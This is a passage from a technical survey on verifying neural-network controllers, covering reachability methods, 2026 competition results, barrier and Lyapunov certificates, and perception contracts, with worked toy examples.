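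Taylor expansions also have a limitation that adding terms cannot remove. They are accurate near the point of expansion, but a reachable set may extend far from it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, demonstrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) over [−1, 1]. Because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. The degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range, and raising the degree makes it even wider. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval at once, gives an enclosure 1.3 times the true range.

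The same thing happens with a sigmoid gate, a smooth switch that blends two control modes. For the gate 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), the nearest singularity is πτ from the switching point. With τ = 0.1, a Taylor expansion centred there can cover at most about 0.31 on either side, and a sharper switch reduces this range further. Xie and Alanwar report that changing only the type of polynomial moved some safety specifications from unknown to proven. This result comes from their own experiment, reported in a preprint, and they say that plants with purely polynomial equations gain nothing. It still points to a real gap, because according to the paper every tool entered in the competition's nonlinear systems category over the last five years relies on Taylor expansions.

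### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA records dependence with a different kind of set. A zonotope describes each state as a fixed centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same factor depend on each other. In the toy loop, let x = a, with a between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between two parallel lines, which gives

h1 = 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25b, h2 = −0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25c,

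where b and c are new factors for the approximation errors. Inserting these into x′ = x − 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 gives

x′ = 0.5a − 0.125b + 0.125c.

The plant and the network both contribute to the factor a, and their contributions partly cancel. The radius is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75, the same as with slope 0.5 in the table.

A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors, such as a² or ab. Many plants have equations that multiply state variables, such as the quadrotor's, which contain its yaw rate times its sideways velocity. If x = a, then x² = a², which lies in [0, 1], while multiplying the interval [−1, 1] by itself gives [−1, 1]. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a plant with polynomial equations in discrete time adds no approximation error of its own. But every multiplication creates more terms, and eventually the tool must merge small terms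 into new independent factors, which discards some of the dependence again.

### Splitting the initial set

Branch and bound works for whole runs as well as single decisions. The tool cuts the initial set into boxes and follows each box separately over the full period.

Everett and colleagues combined fast linear bounds with splitting and compared the result with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. By their measurements, the combination reduced the excess size of the reachable sets fivefold and took a 150th of the computing time.

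Each variable that a tool cuts multiplies the number of boxes. In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach needed 240 boxes for one cart-and-spring controller. But cutting a few variables is often enough. For the simple car model, JuliaReach cut one variable into three parts and another into seven and left the other two whole, giving 21 boxes. The boxes are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel.

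### Working backward from the target

A tool can also work backward from the unsafe set and compute which states lead to it. In the toy loop, the states that violate |x| ≤ 1 after one step are those with |x| > 2, and after five steps those with |x| > 32. The initial set [−1, 1] contains none of them.

With disturbances, the states that may reach a target differ from those that must reach it. Suppose each step of the toy loop adds a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.25. From any state with |x| ≤ 0.3, the loop reaches the goal in one step whatever the disturbance. From any state with |x| ≤ 0.7, at least one disturbance takes it there in one step. Proving that the loop reaches its goal requires the smaller set, and an approximation of that set may leave out some of its states but must not add any. To prove that the loop avoids danger, we need the set of all states that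 may end in danger, so an approximation must include every one of them, even if it also includes some safe states.

Backward analysis is awkward for neural networks because they cannot be inverted. For example, a ReLU that outputs 0 could have had any negative input. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use optimisation instead. To find a box around the states that may lead to a target, they minimise and maximise each state variable in turn, under the constraints that the state lies in the operating region and its successor in the target. The constraints also include a mixed-integer encoding of the network and an enclosure of the plant's equations. They then repeat the calculation with the resulting box as the operating region, which tightens all the bounds, until the box stops shrinking. On a model of a rotating rigid body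 with six state variables, the final box had less than a 2,900th of the volume that an earlier method produced.

To find states that are guaranteed to reach the goal, their best-performing method samples points from the larger box and keeps those that forward analysis proves will reach the goal. It then fits a new box among these points and accepts it only if forward analysis of the whole box proves that every state in it will reach the goal.

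The FABRIC strategy runs forward analysis for at least three quarters of the steps and backward analysis for the rest. The loop reaches its goal if the forward set lies inside the backward set at the step where the two analyses meet. It avoids the unsafe set if no forward set overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward set also contains no states that may lead there.

Whether FABRIC saves time depends on the plant. For the largest controller of the simple car model, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the reach property and 409 for the avoid property, which is about 3.7 times as fast overall. FABRIC was slower on the cart and spring because forward analysis takes only two or three seconds there. On the rotating body, forward analysis took up to two hours, and FABRIC took up to twice as long to prove both properties.

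### Unlimited time

Every method so far covers a fixed number of steps. For unlimited time, a classical result shows that no algorithm can answer every reachability question about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) notes that even simple reachability questions are undecidable for general hybrid systems. These questions become decidable under strong restrictions, for example in timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks.

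The problem remains undecidable for neural network control loops even when the plant is simple. In the two-counter machine construction by Schilling and Zimmermann, the plant only copies the network's output. They also show that the problem stays undecidable for a network with one hidden layer, provided that the layer is wide, and even with a single initial state.

If the plant is piecewise linear and the controller is a ReLU network, each step of the loop turns any polyhedron of states into a finite number of polyhedra, which an algorithm can compute exactly. By checking one step after another, the algorithm will eventually find an unsafe state if the loop can reach one, but it may run forever if the loop is safe. Safety over a fixed number of steps is decidable for such plants, although the number of polyhedra can grow at every step. Tools for general plants avoid running forever by fixing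 a time limit and returning "unknown" when they can't reach an answer. Proving safety for all time requires a different kind of argument, based on certificates.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is the best public record of what these methods achieve on closed loops. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, with all software packaged in containers on the same server:

- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both network and plant.
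- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and splits the initial set.
- immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses intervals and polytopes together with CROWN bounds, and treats every controller as acting continuously.
- JuliaReach, written by a group from several universities, combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant.

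The organisers do not rank the tools. Each team chooses which benchmarks to enter and may adjust its settings for each one, and the reported times do not include the hours people spent making these adjustments. The table shows selected verdicts, with times in seconds. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.5 |
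| Quadrotor | verified, 33.4 | verified, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67.3 | – | verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
| Collision avoidance, climb rate −22.5, middle acceleration | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.4 | – | verified, 0.001 |
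| Collision avoidance, climb rate −28.5, middle acceleration | falsified, 0.06 | falsified, 0.03 | – | falsified, under 0.001 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 411.6 | verified, 134.9 | – | not verified |
| Navigation, set-based training | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22.5 | verified, 32.6 | verified, 7.6 |

All four tools verify cruise control easily, as expected for a system that starts with so much distance to spare. The quadrotor and the double pendulum are more informative because the tools' results differ. CORA handled the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach but did not verify the less robust pendulum controller, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved correct after splitting the initial set into 225 and 72 boxes, respectively. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds on the pendulum, so its "unknown" result is weak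 evidence of what the method could do with more splitting. These differences are a reason to try several tools when verifying a controller.

The pendulum controllers' names are confusing because the "more robust" one fails, but the two face different requirements. The less robust controller has to keep all four state variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second, and the more robust one has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The more robust controller's counterexample starts at the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3. JuliaReach's counterexample for the airplane also starts from the highest value of each variable. Falsification is fast because a single run that violates the requirement is enough.

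A verdict can be falsified because no network could satisfy the specification from some of the starting states. In the collision avoidance benchmark, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is already descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above and descends at 28.5 feet per second, the separation falls to about 93 feet after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up from the first second at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the most that any advisory allows. At 25.5 feet per second, it falls to about 99.5 feet, which also violates the specification. At 22.5 feet per second, the strongest climb keeps the two at least 105 feet apart, so the verdict starts to depend on which acceleration the pilot chooses.

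Spacecraft docking is still unsolved. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that grows with its distance from the target, for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification, while the CORA team reports that the reachable set CORA computes explodes over time. The spacecraft can also start close to the limit. At the corner of the initial set nearest the target, its speed can be 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, a margin of less than 2 per cent. JuliaReach could prove the specification once the range of both initial velocity components was halved, which lowers the maximum speed at that corner to 0.198.

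Balancing a pole on a cart is nearly as hard. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers 10 seconds, so the analysis needs 500 rounds, compared with 50 for cruise control. Every round adds some error. CORA's proof covers 40 per cent of the initial set's width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3 per cent of the set's volume. No other tool proved anything on this benchmark.

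The report is inconsistent about one benchmark, which involves controlling the orientation of a rigid body. The text lists the controller as verified by immrax, but the results table marks it as falsified.

### Small networks and slow progress

The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs that act directly on the plant. By contrast, the strongest tools for verifying single decisions can handle some networks with millions of parameters.

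The plant is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers with half, the same and double the number of neurons used in the competition. For the rotating body, forward analysis took 6,980, 5,823 and 7,223 seconds, so quadrupling the number of neurons made almost no difference. Most of the computation went into the plant. Network size did matter for the simple car, where the largest controller took more than twice as long as the smallest. Plants with linear equations are much easier to analyse, and Everett and colleagues analysed one with 270 state variables.

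The competition changes little from one year to the next. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, which were already in use in 2024. NNV did not return in 2026, and the other four tools solved essentially the same instances as in 2025. The biggest improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, which cut the time for the less robust pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14 and for one cart-and-spring controller from 232 seconds to 66.

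Part of the reason is that CORA and CROWN-Reach between them already settle every benchmark except docking and the full version of the pole on a cart. The organisers say that larger networks and richer plants would drive the next phase of development. Until they add such benchmarks, the results cannot show whether the tools can handle them.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Another way to get more proofs is to change the controller. The navigation benchmark has two networks that must each steer a robot around an obstacle and into a goal region within 6 seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and both satisfy the specification. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The other comes from a training algorithm that represents the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusts the weights using the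 whole set.

CORA had to split the initial set recursively to verify the standard controller, which took 411.6 seconds. It verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 boxes for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-trained one, and ran six times faster on the latter. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

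The toy loop suggests how two networks that do the same job can differ so much. If we replace the neuron h1, which has weight −0.5, with two identical copies whose weights are −5.5 and +5, the weights still sum to −0.5, so the network computes exactly the same action for every input. But the verifier approximates each copy separately. The zonotope calculation now gives x′ = 0.5a plus errors of up to 2.75, so the radius after one step is 3.25 instead of 0.75. Ordinary training does not discourage large weights that cancel each other out, because they do not change what the controller does. Training on sets can penalise them if its objective includes the network's computed output range.

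The navigation benchmark covers one pair of networks on one task, so the factor of 180 will not carry over to other controllers. Even on the same pair, CROWN-Reach's results show a much smaller factor. But the effect had the same direction in all three tools that were run on both networks. An engineer who can still retrain a controller may make more progress by retraining it than by giving the verifier more time.

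## Proving safety for all time with certificates

A certificate can cover unlimited time, whereas a reachability proof covers only the steps it computes. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, and the proof only has to show how that number can change in one step. The invariant f = i! in the factorial loop works the same way. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, groups such loop invariants with the energy-like functions of control theory and points out that the hard part in both cases is finding the function.

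### Barrier functions

A barrier function B separates the states that the loop can reach from the unsafe ones. For a loop that moves in steps, with g(x) for the state that follows x, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

Safety follows by induction. Every run starts with B ≤ 0, each step preserves this, and no unsafe state has B ≤ 0, so no run ever reaches one. The states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant set, meaning the loop cannot leave the set once it enters.

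In the toy loop, B(x) = x² − 1 satisfies all three conditions. It is at most 0 on the initial interval [−1, 1] and positive wherever |x| > 1. The next state is 0.5x, so B becomes 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75 on the interval.

The same certificate works for many other controllers. Suppose a trained network replaces the toy network, and its action differs from −0.5x by at most 0.5 everywhere on [−1, 1]. Then u = −0.5x + e with |e| ≤ 0.5, and

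x′ = x + u = 0.5x + e, so |x′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The next state is back in [−1, 1], where the same bound applies again. To prove |x| ≤ 1 for all time, a verifier only has to analyze one pass through the network and show that u + 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on a single box.

A controller can pass this test without driving the state to zero. The test allows u = 0 at x = 1, and a loop with that action stays at 1 forever. A safe controller can also fail the test, as u = −1.5x does because it differs from −0.5x by 1 at the ends of the interval. Its next state is −0.5x, so it is just as safe as the original loop.

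For a plant that moves continuously, the third condition can be weaker. A run that goes from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 has a last moment at which B = 0, and B cannot be falling at that moment, so it is enough that B is falling wherever it equals zero. The rate at which B changes along the motion is called its Lie derivative. It is the sum, over the state variables, of the slope of B in each variable times that variable's rate of change. If the toy controller acted continuously, so that dx/dt = −0.5x, the Lie derivative of x² − 1 would be 2x · (−0.5x) = −x², which is −1 at both ends of the interval, where B = 0. A run that moves in steps can jump across B = 0 without landing on it, so it needs the condition on the whole set.

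### Lyapunov functions

Tools usually check the Lyapunov conditions (V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step) on a box around the equilibrium. To see why these conditions imply stability, suppose V and g are continuous, and choose a level c such that the set of all states with V ≤ c is closed, bounded and contained in the box.

A run that starts in this set stays there, because V never rises. V keeps falling along the run but cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the run would stay where L ≤ V ≤ c. On that region the decrease V(x) − V(g(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value m above zero, and after more than c/m steps V would be negative. So L is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium. Smaller levels c give smaller sets, so a run that starts close enough also stays close.

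The proof covers the set V ≤ c, which may be much smaller than the box. For example, a loop with x′ = −0.8x and V(x) = x² can be checked on the box [−0.5, 1]. V decreases everywhere in the box, but a start at 1 leads to −0.8, which is outside the box, where the decrease has not been checked. The largest set V ≤ c inside this box is [−0.5, 0.5]. Such a set is a proven part of the region of attraction, the set of all starts from which the loop converges.

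Tools that work with bounds have difficulty proving the strict inequality near the equilibrium. In the toy loop, the decrease is x² − (0.5x)². On a box [−r, r], interval bounds put the first term in [0, r²] and the second in [0, 0.25r²], so the lower bound on the decrease is −0.25r². This is negative however small r is, so splitting the box further doesn't help, because some smaller box will still contain zero.

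Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. Their example code for a system with two state variables requires

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

This forces V to fall whenever it is above 0.00001. Below that level V may rise again, so proving convergence to the equilibrium itself requires a separate argument.

### Searching with a learner and a verifier

For the toy loop one can guess the certificate. For larger systems, researchers often train a neural network to be the certificate, and the search alternates between two programs:

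1. A learner trains the network B until it satisfies the conditions at a finite number of sampled states.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, B is a certificate and the search ends.
4. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The verifier is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether some choice of numbers makes a logical formula true. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao used the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), where the learner adjusts a controller and its Lyapunov function together. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among works that relaxed the conditions to suit the solver. Common relaxations leave out a neighbourhood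 of the equilibrium or replace functions such as sines with polynomials.

In the toy loop, such a search can go on forever. The learner proposes functions of the form B(x) = x² − c. It starts with one initial state, 0.5, and one unsafe state, 1.5, and always chooses c halfway between the limits set by its samples.

| Round | Proposed c | Counterexample from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | unsafe state 1.1, where B = −0.04 |
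| 2 | 0.73 | initial state 1, where B = 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.105 | unsafe state 1.05, where B = −0.0025 |
| 4 | 1.051 | unsafe state 1.02, where B = −0.011 |

Only c = 1 is valid, because the initial set touches the unsafe set. The proposals get closer to 1 but never reach it, and every round produces a new counterexample. If the unsafe states began at |x| > 1.2 instead, any c from 1 to 1.44 would be valid, and the first proposal would be a certificate. A specification that leaves a gap between the initial and unsafe sets makes the search much easier.

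The search can also fail because no function of the chosen form is a certificate. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons about a plant with two state variables and polynomial equations that is stable from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Training may also get stuck, or the verifier may run out of time on a valid candidate.

A safe loop always has a certificate, as Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) note in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. One example is the function B that equals −1 on every state the loop can reach and 1 on all others. It satisfies the three conditions, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable set, which the tools could not compute. Because reachability over unlimited time is undecidable, no algorithm can find a certificate for every safe loop and also recognise every unsafe one.

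A failed search for a certificate is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. Neither are the verifier's counterexamples, which refute only the proposed function and may be states that the loop never visits. Suppose all runs of the toy loop start in [−0.5, 0.5], and the network uses u = −0.5x except near |x| = 1, where it pushes outwards. The function x² − 1 fails because of the states near |x| = 1, although no run gets there, while x² − 0.25 is a valid certificate.

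Experiments confirm that a search for a certificate can fail on a safe system. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran FOSSIL, a tool that implements the learner-verifier method, ten times on each of 13 systems, changing only the random initial weights of the certificate network. FOSSIL found a certificate in seven of the ten runs on a system with six state variables, and in eight of the ten runs on a system with eight state variables. Other tools proved both systems safe.

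### Checking a finished controller

Checking a candidate also takes a lot of computation. According to Li and colleagues, SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. Another common method, sum-of-squares programming, proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It applies only to polynomials, so it cannot handle most networks. α,β-CROWN can check a condition such as V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0 directly, with the certificate, the controller and the plant combined in one function.

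*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) applies this to controllers that nobody may change, such as one a manufacturer submits to a regulator. It uses α,β-CROWN to check whether one step of the whole loop maps a box into itself. If so, the box is invariant by the same induction as before.

But many safe loops have no invariant box. One example is the plant from the previous section that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. A rotated box has the same area as the original, so it fits inside the original only if the two coincide, and they never coincide after a 45-degree rotation. Every disc around the origin is invariant, but α,β-CROWN needs a box as its input.

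Song and colleagues avoid this problem by training an invertible network to map the state space to new coordinates in which a fixed cube, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, is invariant. During training they simulate three steps from many points of the cube and penalise runs that leave a slightly smaller cube. Some of these points come from a gradient search for the worst violations. α,β-CROWN then checks the loop in the new coordinates. If the cube is invariant there, the corresponding curved set is invariant in the original coordinates.

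They tested 45 controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning software, and found an invariant set for every one.

| Plant | State variables | Neurons | Controllers | Volume of the proven set | Volume preferred by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 1.8 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 20 | 0.033 to 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 51.2 |

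The success rate looks less impressive for the aircraft because the proven set has at most 0.025 per cent of the preferred volume. The set typically spans between 0.3 and 2.4 units in each variable, but by a rough calculation it fills only 0.3 per cent of the box with those dimensions. An operator therefore could not describe the safe starts by giving a range for each variable, and would need a program to check whether a given state is in the set.

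An older method, which Song and colleagues used for comparison, found no invariant set for any of the 45 controllers. This is weak evidence against the older method, because it normally adjusts the controller to suit the proof, and they had to switch that part off since the controllers were fixed. They also let α,β-CROWN run for as long as it needed, so the success rate does not apply to a fixed time budget. Users must still check that the proven set contains the starting states they need and no unsafe states.

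### Making the training loss a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the learner and the verifier by training on sets, as in the navigation benchmark, but here the trained network is the certificate. They compute the training error from bounds over whole zonotopes of states, so an error of zero also rules out violations between sampled points.

The loss has one part for each barrier condition in continuous time. The first part is zero only if the lower bound on B over the unsafe set is above zero, and the second is zero only if the upper bound on B over the initial set is at most zero. The third concerns the Lie derivative where B = 0. The set where B = 0 moves whenever training changes the network, so the program has to find it again in each round. To do this, the program splits the state space and discards every piece on which B provably has no zero. It then bounds the Lie derivative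 on the remaining pieces. Once the total loss is zero, the bounds prove all three conditions, so no separate verification is needed.

The 13 test systems had between two and nine state variables, and the certificate networks had at most a few dozen neurons. The new method succeeded in all ten runs on each system, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. It was faster than FOSSIL on nine systems. Its largest advantage was on the system with eight state variables, where it took 1.0 second and FOSSIL took 47.7. On a system with exponential terms, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

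The perfect success rate depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. In a separate test on the system with exponential terms, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried 12 combinations of network and splitting parameters. Eight never succeeded, and the best succeeded in nine runs out of ten. None of the systems had a neural controller. The plants were ordinary differential equations, and the only network was the certificate.

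### Thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues certify far larger systems by assuming that the plant is monotone, meaning that raising some state variables or inputs can never lower any variable in the next state. Motorway traffic is a common example, since more cars now do not lead to fewer cars later. Alavi and colleagues also assume that the unsafe set is upper closed, meaning that a state stays unsafe if any of its variables increases. Limits such as "no road section may hold more than 40 cars" define unsafe sets of this kind.

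With these two assumptions, checking a few corner points is enough to verify a whole region. The toy loop is monotone because 0.5x grows with x. Suppose only states with x > 1 are unsafe. Simulating one step from the highest start, x = 1, gives 0.5, and monotonicity guarantees that every lower start leads to 0.5 or less. One simulator query therefore proves the step safe for the whole interval, without requiring the plant's equations.

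For larger systems, the method divides the state space into boxes and trains a certificate network that is itself monotone. Such a certificate takes its highest value on a box at the top corner and its lowest at the bottom corner, so it is enough to check the conditions at the corners. Alavi and colleagues prove that every safe monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set has a monotone certificate, so the restriction does not make any such system impossible to certify.

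K-inductive certificates also relax the step condition. The certificate's value must be below a threshold in the first K states of every run, and whenever it has been below the threshold for K states in a row, it must also be below it in the next state. With K = 1, this is the ordinary barrier condition. A larger K requires more simulation but can reduce the number of boxes needed.

| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Seconds |
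|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Oscillators wired like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 |

For comparison, FOSSIL certified the population model with two state variables in 47.5 seconds, but found no certificate within 12 hours for the model with three. The number of state variables is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when one method can use structure that the other ignores. Small systems can be hard even for a method that uses the structure. A traffic model with only two state variables needed 103,000 boxes when K was 1.

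The success of the search also depended on the choice of certificate network. For the 2,000-variable population model, the search found no certificate in 12 hours with an ordinary monotone network, but took about a minute with a specially designed network that had the same number of parameters. Alavi and colleagues say that training is not guaranteed to reach zero loss.

The oscillator result is for a monotone controller trained together with the certificate, not for an existing controller. Many of the machines in the earlier sections are also not monotone. A pendulum, for example, swings back, so pushing it further to one side now may put it further to the other side later. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments cover only plants that are already monotone.

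### Certificates proposed by a language model

LLM2Cert, the system that Cao and colleagues built, has a language model write the certificate as a formula. If the plant needs a controller, the model writes a formula for that too. LLM2Cert derives a list of conditions from the formula and tests them on sampled states, which eliminates bad candidates quickly. It then sends each remaining condition either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or to Lean, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a written mathematical proof, in Lean's case with a small trusted core.

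If the solvers time out or give an inconclusive answer, a language model tries to write a Lean proof of the same condition. It may change the proof but not the statement. Failed proofs and counterexamples go back to the model that proposes certificates, which can try up to five candidates.

One worked example has two state variables, and its equations contain a cosine:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

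Runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the actions u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with a certificate that, in the sign convention used here, is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The initial states lie inside the unit circle and the unsafe ones outside it, so what remains is to show that B falls everywhere on the circle. There its Lie derivative is

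−2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) − 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ − 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² and x₂² are each at most 1, so the first two terms are at most −x₁² and −x₂², which add up to −1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5, so the third term is at most 0.7. The last term is never positive, because a cosine is at least −1. The sum is therefore at most −0.3, so no run can cross the circle outwards. The only solver that could handle this condition timed out because of the cosine. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at the proof.

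Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems about stability and safety, 80 of them from earlier papers. It verified 81 and left 24 unresolved. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. Of the 81 certificates, 41 involved only polynomials, and the solvers could prove all of these. The solvers could prove just 18 of the other 40, while Lean could prove 34. The first Lean proof failed for 26 conditions. The language model repaired 21 of these proofs when it received detailed, structured error messages, but just one when it was told only that the proof had failed.

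Five earlier pipelines, which used relaxed conditions, found certificates for 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them supported. When Cao and colleagues checked these certificates against the exact conditions, only 11 passed. The failed checks leave the other 8 problems without a proof of the original claim, but they do not prove that those systems are unstable or unsafe. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 problems, although it missed two that an older tool had solved.

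These results do not measure how well LLM2Cert would handle a trained neural controller. The controller in the worked example is a short formula, which makes a written proof possible. A Lean proof for a trained network with hundreds of neurons would have to cover far more cases.

### What each proof assumes about the plant

| Work | Required knowledge of the plant | Time | Controller covered |
|---|---|---|---|
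| Song and colleagues | equations for one control period | steps | a finished neural network |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | differential equations | continuous | none in the experiments |
| Alavi and colleagues | a simulator, and the knowledge that the plant is monotone | steps | none, or a network trained with the certificate |
| Cao and colleagues | equations written as formulas | both | a formula from the language model |

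The simulator queries that Alavi and colleagues use cannot establish that a plant is monotone. Monotonicity has to be known from physics or from the design, and the certificate proves nothing if the plant is not monotone.

Song and colleagues prove invariance only at the sampling instants, so users of their method must also bound how far the state can move during one control period and check that the enlarged set is still safe. They suggest skipping this step when the period is very short, but call that an empirical relaxation, and without the step the proof does not cover the continuous plant. Conversely, continuous-time conditions do not cover a digital controller that holds its output between samples, as the competition's inverted pendulum showed.

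Random disturbances with no upper limit need a different kind of certificate, because a large enough disturbance could push the state anywhere. Abate describes certificates called supermartingales, which must not rise on average but may rise in a particular run. If such a certificate is never negative and starts at 0.01, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent, which bounds the probability of failure but does not rule failure out.

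An engineer can also use a certificate's margin to work out how much error in the plant model is tolerable. In the original toy loop, the next state always lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the real plant could differ from the model by up to 0.5 at every step and still stay within [−1, 1]. The trained network that deviates from −0.5x by up to 0.5 may leave none of this margin. If it chooses u = 0 at x = 1, an unmodelled push of 0.01 is enough to violate the specification.

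## Controllers whose state is hidden or whose plant is unknown

Most of the proofs so far started from a complete state-transition system. For many controllers that people want to use, nobody can write one down. A camera-driven controller acts on pixels while the specification speaks of positions, and no equation says which pixels a position produces. The relation between one state and the next therefore has a gap in the middle. When engineers learn the plant model from data, the whole relation is an estimate. With robots and software agents that run on large language models, even the set of states is unclear, because it includes text, software tools and whatever other people do on the internet. (A controller with internal memory has hidden state too, but that state sits inside the program, where a tool can read it.)

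*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. Researchers usually assume something about the unknown part, such as a limit on its error, and prove safety under that assumption.

### How much measurement error the toy loop tolerates

Suppose the toy controller receives y = x + e instead of the true state x. Its action is −0.5y, so

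x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

If the measurement error e never exceeds b in size, the action is off by at most 0.5b. The previous section showed that the certificate x² − 1 allows errors of up to 0.5 in the action, so the proof that |x| ≤ 1 for all time still holds for any measurement error up to 1, even if the error takes its worst value at every step. Larger errors can break this bound, since a start at x = 1 with e = −1.2 leads to x = 1.1.

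The manufacturer of a simple distance sensor can often state a bound on its error. A camera has no such bound, because the image depends on light, rain, skid marks and other traffic as well as on position. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) states that "there is no known way to mathematically model what images are possible" in a given state. A verifier can bound a network's output over a box of pixel values, but no such box contains only the photographs taken three metres left of a runway's centre line. A box covering every possible pixel value contains them, but it also contains every pattern of random noise, and the bound over it is too wide to be useful.

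### Contracts on the perception error

A perception contract splits the problem into a part that tools can prove and a part that people can only test. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set of permitted estimates, M(x), under two conditions:

- Correctness: from every state in an invariant set, the loop stays in that set whichever permitted estimate the controller receives.
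- Conformance: in every state of the invariant set, and under every environmental condition covered, the real perception system produces an estimate in M(x).

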